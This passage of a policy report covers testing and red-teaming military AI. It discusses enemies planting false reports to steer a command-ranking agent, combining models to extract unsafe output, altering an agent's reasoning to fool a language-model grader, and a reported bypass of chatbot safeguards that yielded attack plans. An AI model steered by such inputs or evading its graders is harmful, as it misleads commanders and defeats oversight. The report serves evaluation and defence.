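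Human supervision suffers when the enemy controls the pace. If an agent normally makes twelve recommendations an hour, the officer has five minutes for each. A series of small raids could raise that to sixty and leave one minute each, just when the enemy sends the report that matters. A commander would therefore learn little from a trial at normal pace about how well officers would supervise the agent during an attack. Richard and colleagues describe how operators can come to approve recommendations without examining them, and recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. They did not assess methods for testing supervision, which would require experiments with people.

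### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". If testing methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that an agent works when advising a single brigade on where to send its reserve, using listed sources. Such a claim is most useful when it also covers what the enemy might do, because an agent that is reliable when its sources are honest may not be reliable when the enemy feeds it false information.

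Testers can also check how an agent reached its answer, including which tools it used and in what order. People read long records slowly, so some researchers use a second language model to grade them. In one experiment the study cites, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues think such graders suit exploration better than certification.

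Rules enforced by a separate program, as in the defence that Narisetty and colleagues tested, give firmer evidence. Such a program could block any movement order that an officer has not approved, but an officer could still approve a bad one.

Testers run the agent many times with the same material, memory and tools, and report how much its answers differ. Without that baseline, they cannot tell a successful deception from ordinary inconsistency. For example, if the agent ranks the north road first in 3 of 20 runs with honest reports, it will sometimes do so in a deception test for reasons unrelated to the deception.

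None of these claims automatically carries over from one agent to a group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with malicious requests less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure does not predict how a headquarters' agents would behave, but it is a good reason to test the assembled system by attacking it. Some evidence can come only from use in the field, and Richard and colleagues propose giving that evidence an expiry date.

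### Crowdsourced red teaming

The Pentagon's best-documented exercise of this kind concerned medicine. In the autumn of 2024, its AI office, the CDAO, and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, asked military health staff to look for faults in three popular language models. More than 200 clinicians and analysts took part, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They tested the models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 potential weaknesses and biases.

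Volunteers worked with fictional patients, and the organisers concealed the models' names to prevent bias, officials explained in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). The office planned to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. It had already held an exercise with a cash bounty in the spring of 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

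The design's main strength is that people who do the work can spot errors an engineer would miss, as when a doctor notices that a summary leaves out an allergy. But the published accounts do not give the number of attempts, so the 800 findings from 200 people cannot be converted into a failure rate. The testers were also prospective users, not people imitating an enemy. The office planned to turn the findings into benchmark data sets for judging future products, which would preserve what the volunteers learned, but as a fixed test. A version for command systems would need staff officers and specialists in deception, with time to try again after each repair.

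Newer tests have targeted widely used models. In November 2026, federal investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and produced detailed plans for terrorist attacks, as Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The investigators acted as malicious users who could prompt the models directly. An enemy outside a headquarters has no account on its command system and has to influence the system through the reports it reads, so command systems need their own tests.

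Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that such exercises are not enough. Like Sinha and colleagues, they find that most AI red teams focus too much on the model, and they add that the teams neglect its users and the decisions that led to building it. They want teams to red-team the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and to test the model as well. Before anyone builds the brigade's agent, for instance, the team would ask whether ranking options needs AI at all. Once the agent is in use, the team would examine how tired officers use its rankings.

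Majumdar and colleagues also want continued monitoring, and say that red teaming is merely a performance unless organisations act on its findings. They note that most testing processes use only English, a serious gap for a model that reads intercepted messages in other languages. They support their case with argument and history, but do not measure whether broader teams find more faults. They also play down the adversarial side of red teaming in favour of collaborative review. A military programme needs both, because colleagues reviewing a design together may not try as hard to deceive the system as an enemy would.

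### A test with false reports and a real staff

Suppose a brigade commander has one reserve battalion and must send it to the north road or the south road, or keep it in the centre. An agent reads fifty reports an hour from drones, patrols, intercepted radio and local residents, and ranks the three options. The enemy column will come from the south and wants the battalion in the north. The figures here are invented.

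The threat model allows the enemy to insert up to five false reports an hour through radio traffic and residents' messages, but not through the brigade's own drones. The enemy can see where the brigade's scouts go and can use the public version of the agent's model. The red team prepares for two weeks with a copy of the agent and some practice staffs. It then chooses its best deception and uses it in every counted session, although it may still react to what each staff does.

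The system under test consists of the agent, its accumulated memory, its display and a staff of three officers from an ordinary brigade, one of them acting as commander. Each staff makes six decisions, and the red team attacks one at random. The officers know they may be deceived but not when. Sixty staffs use the agent. Another sixty work from the same stream of reports without it, and the red team may prepare a separate deception for them. People are easy to deceive too, so the brigade needs this second group to learn whether the agent makes matters worse.

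The main measure is how often the battalion is on the north road when the column arrives. It depends on the agent and the officers together:

D = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of attacks that lead the agent to rank the north road first, a is how often the commander then follows it, and b is how often the commander sends the battalion north anyway when the agent has not ranked that road first. If q is 50 per cent, a is 70 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the deception works 40 per cent of the time. If the developer then improves the agent so that q falls to 30 per cent, but the officers come to trust it more and a rises to 95 per cent, the deception still works 35.5 per cent of the time, with b unchanged. A test of the agent alone would show a large improvement, even though the commander would send the battalion north almost as often as before.

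Before the test, the officials who will decide whether to field the agent set 20 per cent as the highest deception rate they can accept. The agent passes if the red team causes the battalion to be misplaced in no more than 6 of the 60 attacked decisions. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the agent would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. The standard is demanding, because an agent and staff with a true rate of 10 per cent would pass only about 61 per cent of the time. With a true rate of 5 per cent, they would pass about 97 per cent of the time.

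The test has two further conditions. First, in the 300 decisions without an attack, staffs with the agent must choose correctly at least as often as staffs without it, and within the same twenty minutes. Otherwise a staff could pass by distrusting every report. Second, when an officer marks a source as false, the agent must produce a new ranking within ten minutes and remove that source's claims from the summary it passes to the next shift. Richard and colleagues include this kind of correction among their claims, and note that a false belief is hard to withdraw once it has spread to other agents.

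The comparison between the two groups is less precise. With sixty staffs in each group, the test would usually detect a rise in successful deceptions from 10 to 30 per cent, but rarely one from 10 to 15 per cent. The test also needs 360 officers. A staff college could supply many of them, though its students would be better rested than a brigade staff in its second week of fighting.

### The 30-day deployment rule

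At six staffs a day, the counted sessions would take 20 days. With two weeks of preparation, testing one use of one agent would take 34 days, before anyone analyses the results or repairs a fault. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) adopted an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that allows less time. It requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A presidential memorandum in June also required deployment within a month, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

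The strategy argues for speed by describing military AI as a race, and says that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. New models are often more capable, and some resist attacks better, so waiting for a test can leave troops with weaknesses that the supplier has already fixed. The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", and lets a new board waive requirements that are not set by law. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the secretary said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

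The strategy also calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Fast updates could help against adaptive opponents, since a deception rehearsed on last month's model may fail on this month's. But an attack can also carry over from one model to another, as happened in the competition that CAISI analysed. An enemy with access to the public version can begin rehearsing on the day of release, perhaps before the Pentagon's own testers have finished.

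Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, and that testing once and deploying forever does not suit models that change constantly. They object that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The number of suppliers cleared for its highest-classification networks rose from one to eight in May, but evaluation staff and infrastructure did not grow to match. The June memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI but named no office to ensure it and directed no money to it. They also fear that compressed evaluation will defeat its purpose, because officers may defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, or may learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has documented and stop using it.

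The law may also slow the schedule. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a guide for programme managers, presents the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act.

Deployment has sometimes taken longer than planned. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). This was OpenAI's first product on the portal, so later updates to ChatGPT may go faster. Approval for use with sensitive unclassified data is little evidence of how a model would handle false reports in a headquarters.

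The Pentagon could resolve part of the conflict by deciding how soon to deploy a new model for each task. A new model could go through automated attacks and a fixed test for regressions, then reach the portal within 30 days for drafting letters and summarising regulations. The brigade's ranking agent would keep its old model until the new one had passed a test with a real staff. The CDAO could also ask suppliers for access before public release, which would give testers more than a month. The strategy does not clearly allow the slower track, because it calls for rapid updates at every level of command. Keeping the older model would also give the enemy more time to study it.

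## From test findings to fielding, and when to test again

After the trial at the bridge, someone has to decide whether the infantry company gets its drones. The testers may give that person a list of forty faults, one reliable way to get the column across, or a report that the red team found nothing. The value of each result depends on how many vehicles an enemy could get across by using it and how hard the red team worked.

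### Reading a red-team result

A count of faults is the easiest result to report, and engineers need the list behind it, but the count can mislead people deciding whether to field a system. A stronger red team finds more faults in the same drone, and a plain count treats a frozen menu the same as a failure to detect a tank under a net. Grading faults by severity helps. According to DOT&E, testers of the F-35 fighter wrote 17 deficiency reports about one version of its software in fiscal 2025 and put six in the most serious category. But a grade is a judgement, and it may come before anyone has seen what an enemy could do with the fault.

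Testers can directly measure how much an attack harms the mission by running crossings with and without it and comparing how many vehicles get through. The invented results below show what testers might find for the drone, alongside the red team's record of its effort and access.

| Finding | Extra vehicles across the bridge | Team's effort before it worked | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's menu freezes for two seconds | 0 | 1 hour | A working drone |
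| The column waits until the drones' batteries run down | 2 | 4 hours | None |
| A locally made net hides a tank from the model | 3 | 30 hours | Wreckage |
| A printed pattern makes a tank look like a lorry | 4 | 900 hours | The model's parameters |

An ordinary battalion could come up with the waiting attack in an afternoon and the net attack within a week. A company facing that battalion should worry about those two first, although the printed pattern gets more vehicles across. If a national laboratory is helping the enemy, the pattern matters too, since ten specialists could put in the 900 hours it takes in little more than two weeks. They would have to do it only once, because every tank in the army could then carry a copy. The effort an attack takes therefore helps predict how soon it may appear, but is a poor guide to how often the enemy will use it afterwards. DARPA's SABER score hides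 this difference because it combines damage, time and cost in one number.

### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose a red team works on the drone for 200 hours without defeating it. If successful attacks, or breaks, would come at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in 200 hours is e^(−200λ). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

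e^(−200λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / 200 ≈ 0.015 an hour

A drone in which a test team would find three breaks on average in 200 hours, or one every 67 hours, still has a 5 per cent chance of showing none in that time. As with the 300 perfect attack runs, a test that finds no breaks therefore rules out only a high rate of them. After such a result, an enemy who spends 2,000 hours, which is ten people working for five weeks, could still expect to find up to 30.

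The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean hours, so testers can work out how many hours a stronger claim would need. Claiming that an enemy with 2,000 hours should expect less than one break would take about 6,000 clean hours, three times the enemy's effort. Claiming that this enemy has less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding any break would take about 117,000, or 58 people working for a year, which few programmes could pay for.

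The bound also holds only for attackers of the same skill and access. If the team had no copy of the model's parameters, its 200 hours are weak evidence about an enemy who has stolen them. Even for the same team, the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Attackers may spend most of the 200 hours learning how the drone works and start to succeed soon afterwards. They may also use up their easy ideas early and then succeed less often. A useful report would state that four people with a working drone, but without its parameters, found no break in 200 hours, because a commander can't judge the result from "no vulnerabilities found" alone.

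### Field, limit, repair or refuse

A commander can field the drones as they are, field them with limits, wait for repairs, or refuse them. In a real programme, senior officials approve fielding and the commander decides how to use the drones, so both need the same findings.

Fielding a drone with known weaknesses can make sense. If eight of ten enemy vehicles cross when the company has no drones, and five cross when it has them and the enemy adapts, the drones help. But they do harm if the company gives up its anti-tank missiles because it expects the drones to stop nine of the ten vehicles, as they did in the scripted crossings.

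Limits restrict a weapon to the conditions in which the evidence supports its use. The US Army set such a limit on a new long-range guided rocket, whose warhead can explode above the ground, on impact or after a delay. The sensor that triggers explosions above the ground kept setting off the warhead too early. In January 2024, the Army approved one version for use on impact only and held back the other, which depends on the sensor, until engineers had redesigned it. According to DOT&E, the operational test supporting this decision consisted of one mission with two rockets, flown the month after the approval.

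The Army could keep to its limit because its own crews choose how the warhead explodes. Limits on the drone work only if they concern something the company controls. The company can keep the drones out of fog or require operators to check the raw video before every attack near a civilian road, but it can't control whether the enemy uses nets.

Repair is the obvious choice when the fault has a known fix and the company can wait, but the wait may be long. The F-35 programme planned three iterations of the software version that drew those 17 reports, and a release in March 2023. By the end of September 2025, it had gone through at least thirteen iterations and still had not released that version. This was ordinary software, and some weaknesses in AI models cannot be completely repaired.

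Refusal makes sense when an attack is cheap, the harm is severe, and neither repairing the system nor limiting its use would prevent it. One example would be a drone that a painted sheet could trick into attacking civilian buses. A refusal can also be temporary. In February 2024, the F-35's operational testers stopped testing the same version because of critical faults and poor stability, and resumed part of the work that October.

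### An assurance case with an expiry date and an owner

Some uncertainty remains whichever option the commander chooses, and an assurance case is a way to write it down. The case needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why results from the range should hold in the field. Here is an invented example for the drone.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and clear weather, a company with software version 14 usually keeps an armoured battalion from getting more than four of ten vehicles across |
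| Evidence | Ten crossings against a free opposing force, 200 clean red-team hours, and a full run of past attacks |
| Argument | The opposing force had the equipment and knowledge that intelligence attributes to the battalion, and ordinary soldiers flew the same version that the company will receive |
| Remaining uncertainty | Coverings nobody tried, and attackers who have the model's parameters |
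| Expiry | 30 days after the last trial, or at once if the software changes or the enemy captures a working drone |
| Owner | A named officer in the brigade, with the power to ground the drones |
| After expiry | Operators search the raw video themselves and treat the model's marks as hints |

With an expiry date, somebody has to produce fresh evidence to keep using the drones in the same way. Otherwise, the drones would stay in use until somebody proved that they had become unreliable, and the company might get that proof only when it lost the bridge. Richard and colleagues take the idea of limiting how long evidence counts from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy, and describe the decision to field an AI agent as a continuing act.

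The owner matters because without one, testers, developers and commanders can each assume that another is watching. Even with an owner, a single officer can keep signing extensions during a battle. Brigades could allow one extension without new tests and require a more senior officer to approve the next, with the reason in writing. That approval wouldn't make the drone any safer, but the senior officer would see how old the evidence is.

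### How fast real opponents adapt

The right expiry date depends on how quickly the enemy finds new counters, and the best public evidence comes from Ukraine. According to *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), an article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 before it was replaced. That fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025.

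Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst, estimated in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to an article from CEPA, a Washington research institute. The war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated that the cycle usually took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Neither article explains how the estimates were made, and the time until a weapon is replaced is not the same as the time until an enemy can beat it.

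Russia's Geran, a long-range attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed, relies partly on satellite navigation. Ukraine jams that navigation, and Russia has responded with antennas that cancel interference from several directions at once. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, an antenna can resist one fewer source of interference than it has elements, so one with four elements can resist three sources and one with eight can resist seven.

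| When in use on the Geran | Antenna elements | Sources of interference it can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2025 | 8, in a circle | 7 |
| March 2025 | 16, in two rings | 15 |
| June 2025 | 16, in a square, alongside versions with 8 and 12 | 15 |
| End of 2025 | 16, in three rows | 15 |

If a Ukrainian unit had shown in late 2023 that jammers in five places could throw a Geran off course, that result would no longer have held for the newest drones by January 2025. The antenna upgrades continued into 2026, when, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, a Ukrainian expert expected antennas with 20 elements that September. In 2025, the antennas changed every two or three months, which is slower than every four to six weeks. But Russia was also changing the drone's radios, cameras, warheads and engine, so anyone defending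 against the whole drone faced more frequent changes.

New equipment can restore an advantage for months. By early summer 2026, Russia's jet-powered drones were flying fast enough that Ukraine intercepted only 50 to 60 per cent of them. A few months later, Ukraine's General Staff reported intercepting 77.4 per cent, according to Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026). The improvement depended partly on things outside the weapons, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) described trouble with the satellite internet service Starlink as a threat to it. Meanwhile, Russia stopped producing one of its jet-powered models in August and moved its factories to two newer ones.

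Other adaptations need no new equipment. From October 2025, Russian armoured units did what the imagined tank crew would do and advanced in fog, which hampered Ukrainian drones with daylight cameras. In early November they broke through around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to many of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the beginning of December and fell to four by the end of the year. CEPA attributes the fall to the cameras, although other conditions at the front also changed in those weeks.

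An opponent's countermeasure can make a working defence look useless. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that when a Ukrainian brigade set up a new jammer, Russian drones at first lost control and then began to fly around the position. An officer who judged the jammer by the number of drones it brought down would have seen that number fall, although the jammer was still forcing the drones onto longer routes. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary".

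Most of this evidence concerns radios, antennas, engines and tactics. An enemy may take longer to work out how to fool an AI model, or less time if a physical net is enough. A new counter every 30 days is a reasonable planning assumption, but it is at the fast end of the evidence.

Peacetime procurement is far slower. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit office, reports that 79 major US programmes expect to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. War doesn't remove the delays by itself. A Ukrainian volunteer organisation told The Strategist that certifying a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months, even though the organisation had written the certification criteria.

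### How often to retest

A simple model shows what such an enemy means for a retest schedule. Suppose new counters arrive at random, one every τ days on average, and testers retest every T days. Each retest finds every counter and fixes it at once. The drone is then safe from the moment of the retest until the next counter arrives. The chance that none has arrived after u days is e^(−u/τ), and averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time in which the enemy has a working counter:

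exposed share = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/τ)) / (T/τ)

With a new counter every 30 days, the drone is exposed 20 per cent of the time if testers retest it every fortnight, 68 per cent if they retest it every quarter, and 92 per cent if they retest it once a year. The other columns use the two ends of Bendett's range.

| Retest interval | New counter every 14 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
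| 14 days | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| 90 days | 84% | 68% | 37% |
| 365 days | 96% | 92% | 76% |

Several assumptions favor the testers. A real red team will miss some counters. Engineers need time to make a repair, and the new software has to reach every drone. A repair can also fail or create a new weakness, and an enemy may work faster once its old methods fail.

Relaxing two of these assumptions changes the result a great deal. With fortnightly retests and a new counter every 30 days, the drone is exposed for 20 per cent of the time. A two-week delay before each repair is enough alone to raise this to 50 per cent, and so is missing half of the existing counters at each retest. With both problems, the drone is exposed for 69 per cent of the time, about the same as with perfect quarterly tests. A programme may therefore gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent tests. Monthly retests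 with immediate repairs would leave the drone exposed for 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for fortnightly retests with a two-week wait.

The model is pessimistic in other ways. It treats any working counter as complete exposure, although some would get only one more vehicle across. It also assumes that a counter reaches every enemy unit the day somebody invents it and stays useful until the testers deal with it. The percentages are more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting how often the company would lose the bridge.

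### What a retest consists of

Manual 5000.101 requires testing to continue after fielding. The first step is monitoring. The company can compare the vehicles that the model marked with those that operators or other units later confirmed. If the model normally misses one confirmed vehicle in ten, the owner of the assurance case could order a retest whenever the model misses five or more in a batch of twenty. This rule would trigger a retest in about 4 per cent of batches if the true miss rate had not changed, and in about 95 per cent if it had risen to 40 per cent.

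These records leave out any tank that nobody saw, so the company should check them against wreckage, captured documents and pictures from other sensors. The rule should also be kept secret, because an enemy who knew it could use a new net sparingly until the day of the attack. Richard and colleagues recommend protecting such thresholds from discovery. They also warn that a standard for normal behaviour that updates itself from recent data can adjust to a slow decline without anyone noticing.

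When performance falls, the company needs to know whether the drone or the enemy has changed. For AI agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified version and giving it a sample of the inputs the fielded version receives. The same method would work for the drone. If the current version does worse on last week's video than the frozen copy, an update is the likely cause. If both do much worse than the certified version did in the trial, the enemy or the conditions have probably changed.

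A fall in performance is one trigger for a retest. Others should apply before performance falls, including a change to the model or camera, a report of a new enemy tactic, the loss of a working drone, a failure in an outside service such as satellite communications, or the expiry date itself. Adding an AI agent to a group in a headquarters should trigger a retest of the whole group, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. Nobody has settled how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue, so a programme will have to start with guesses and adjust them.

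Not every change needs a full trial. Richard and colleagues point to change control plans, which US medical device regulators use to authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. A plan for the drone might let the developer adjust the model's alarm threshold within a stated range after an overnight check, but require a new field trial if the developer changed the camera.

The overnight check would use a regression suite built from past attacks. It includes every attack that has worked, with enough detail about the covering, light, distance and route for another team to repeat it. Developers can run the picture-based cases on every new version, but the field cases need a few flights. Old cases belong in the suite because a new version can break functions that used to work. Many of those 17 F-35 deficiency reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E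 took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

A version that passes the suite no longer loses to old attacks, but new adversaries may still beat it, as they beat KataGo's repaired networks. Each retest therefore needs new attackers, because people who have tested five versions of the same drone will tend to go back to what worked before. A programme could replace half the team each time and withhold the list of past attacks from the newcomers for the first few days. Their early attempts would show what an enemy might try without that history, and the list would then help them look for variations.

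When a trigger occurs, the owner should immediately impose the limits written into the assurance case, since the retest may take weeks. The retest starts with the regression suite because it is cheap to run, then moves on to a few days of new attacks. A new trial at the bridge is worth the expense if the attackers find something serious, or if the enemy has changed its tactics or equipment in a way that a laboratory can't reproduce.

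Returning to an earlier version is the fastest remedy for a bad update, if the company has kept the old software and can load it in the field. But the earlier version still has the weakness that the update fixed, and the enemy may know about it. For example, if version 15 can find tanks under the new net but often fails in snow, the company may do better with version 14 when it snows, despite the net. If the agent has a memory, going back also erases what it has recorded since the earlier copy was made, including accurate reports.

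### Electronic warfare's older answer

For decades, air forces have updated their equipment to keep up with changing enemies. Many military aircraft carry a receiver that detects enemy radar. It measures signal features, such as frequency and pulse length, and compares them with a library of known radars stored in a mission data file. If the enemy changes a radar, the receiver may fail to recognise it until somebody updates the library. The US Air Force calls this work electronic warfare integrated reprogramming and divides it into four steps: detect a change, determine its impact, reprogram the equipment and field the new version.

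*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Air Force by the research organisation RAND, found that this process takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The time depends on the size of the change and its priority, which can be routine, urgent or emergency. Urgent changes usually go into the mission data file, because a routine update to the aircraft's main software can take up to two years.

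This was fast enough when radars changed over decades, and it still is for simple threats that analysts study in peacetime. For advanced radars that can alter their signals, Vedula and colleagues estimate that updates have to arrive within weeks or months in peacetime. In combat, the Air Force would have at most a few minutes.

AI programmes can borrow the idea of separating the data file from the main software. The drone's list of warning signs for operators could change every day, its alarm threshold every week and its model every month. Small changes still need tests. Vedula and colleagues note that a new data file can significantly affect an aircraft's behaviour, so the Air Force has to validate it before use. Programmers also told them that they sometimes put a workaround in the data file to make the system respond correctly until a proper software fix arrives. These workarounds can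 clash with the later fix, so each one should have its own expiry date.

Fast updates also need practice. In a Red Flag air combat exercise described by Breaking Defense (2023), a unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat missing from its data files. An intelligence team on the ground sent its data to specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, who returned an updated file in time for the unit's next mission. Koslov, of the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, said the process had still broken down at one point. Exercises can reveal such faults without the loss of real aircraft. The Air Force has since worked on a faster procedure built around a risk matrix for mission data, according to Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*.

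The old method's main limit is that its library contains only radars already observed, and some modern radars can generate a new signal during a flight. A drone programme that only adds pictures of captured nets to its training data has the same problem.

Vedula and colleagues recommend moving towards "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which machine learning lets an aircraft recognise and counter new signals in flight. If that succeeds, the delay could almost disappear, but testing would be harder because the aircraft's behaviour might change during a flight. Testers would have to assess how the system learns as well as what it can do on one day. An enemy could also send signals meant to make it learn the wrong response.

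### Cost, tired testers and bad repairs

Frequent retesting is expensive. If every fortnightly retest repeated the twenty crossings of the original trial, the brigade would run 520 crossings a year, each needing a column and a defending company. Equipment costs also rise because some of the equipment is always in repair. To have eight F-35s ready for most test missions, DOT&E expects the programme to plan for twelve.

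A cheaper schedule could include the regression suite on every version, a week of attacks by four people each month and a free trial at the bridge twice a year. The brigade would learn less about changes in enemy tactics between trials, so it would rely more on monitoring. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how serious losing the bridge would be, which the brigade can judge better than the test office.

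People also tire. Attackers run short of ideas, operators stop reporting small oddities, and an official who has approved twenty retests may sign the next one without reading it. A run of clean results could then come from tired testers as easily as from a better drone. Occasionally planting a few known weaknesses would help show which is the cause. Staff may also leave. The F-35 programme held only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because its test team had lost so many people, and DOT&E also blamed funding priorities. A schedule that depends on a small group of specialists should include time to train their replacements.

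More frequent repairs can introduce more faults, but retesting after each repair interval also finds those faults sooner. Suppose one repair in ten introduces a serious new fault, and the next retest finds it. With fortnightly repairs, the drone would gain 2.6 new faults a year and keep each for 14 days, a total of about 36 days. With quarterly repairs, it would gain 0.4 faults a year and keep each for about 90 days, also a total of about 36 days. More frequent repairs are therefore no worse if each carries the same risk. A quarterly update would probably carry more risk, since it has to include several fixes at once.

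Frequent changes have another drawback. Clean hours, like the 300 perfect runs, are evidence about one version, and a drone that changes every fortnight will never build up 6,000 of them on any single version. Engineers can preserve more of the evidence by changing as little as possible each time. After a small adjustment to the alarm threshold, most earlier findings should still hold.

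## Who runs the tests, and which reforms have been proposed

A brigade that retests its own drones also chooses the attackers, the materials they may use and the day of the trial. The programme office makes the same choices during development and has more reason to misuse them, because its budget may depend on the drone passing. It can make the test easier without falsifying anything, for example by giving the column's commander two days to prepare when intelligence suggests two weeks, forbidding smoke on safety grounds, or hiring a red team that has never worked on drones. There can be a good reason for each decision, but the drone may still stop nine in ten vehicles on the range and only five in ten at the real bridge.

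Outsiders can check a fixed test fairly easily, for example by seeing whether the test pictures include tanks under camouflage nets. An adaptive trial is harder to check because its record shows only what the opposing force did, not what a better one would have tried. Whoever chooses the opponent therefore strongly influences the result, which is the main reason to give that choice to someone who gains nothing if the system passes.

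Outside testers need weeks to learn a system that its engineers already know, and they may delay a useful weapon over faults that its users could tolerate. Independence also doesn't guarantee skill, since a weak outside team will miss as much as a weak team from the programme.

### The office Congress created

Congress set up the operational test office, DOT&E, because it feared that the services were testing weapons poorly and that lawmakers were not hearing about it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). A later letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), co-signed by Representative Donald Norcross, cites the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's failed tests as examples from that period. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5.

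DOT&E influences the choice of enemy through its legal powers before and after a test. On a major programme, operational testing can't begin until the office has approved the plan, so it can reject a plan whose opposing force has no jammers. After the test, the programme can't go into full production until the office has reported to the secretary and Congress. The law requires only this report, not the "signoff" that CBS News describes. The secretary may therefore still buy a weapon that the office has judged ineffective, although Congress will have the finding.

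The arrangement has two weak points. The secretary controls the staff and budget of an office that may criticise the secretary's purchases. The legal duty also covers only programmes above certain cost thresholds and others that the office or the secretary designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A cheap drone that a service buys quickly may fall into neither group.

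### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, put its senior executives on leave and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. That would be about 80 per cent of the office's annual cost at the time, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million.

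News reports and officials have given at least five different figures for the size of the staff before the cut, partly because some counted posts and others counted people.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Civilian posts authorised before the order | Press accounts of GAO's 2026 review |
| 118 | Civilian employees | CBS News |
| 106 | Authorised civilian posts that somebody held | Breaking Defense |
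| 94 | People employed, of whom 82 were civilians and 12 military | Military Times, 2025 |
| 89 | Authorised civilian posts, added up by area | GAO's table for May 2025 |
| 30 | Civilian posts in June 2025, after the order | GAO's table |
| 45 | Civilian posts by September 2025, and still in January 2026 | Military Times, 2026, and GAO's table |

The most useful comparison is of authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30 and then recovered to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 20 of the 126 were vacant. The count of 82 civilians in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) may leave out staff on loan from the services, whom the order sent back. The 89 posts in GAO's table may exclude two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, although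 the table doesn't explain the gap. On any of these counts, the office had far fewer civilians in early 2026 than before the order.

### What the cuts did

In June 2026, GAO reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who assess particular programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as a gap, according to Military Times (2026). This matters for AI because an enemy is likely to try jamming before more elaborate methods, and an officer who doesn't know modern jammers may approve a test that uses an old one.

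The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Staff cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or lost their funding. In some cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee the programme. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about 2.1 before the order to 3.8 afterwards, although many of those posts were administrative.

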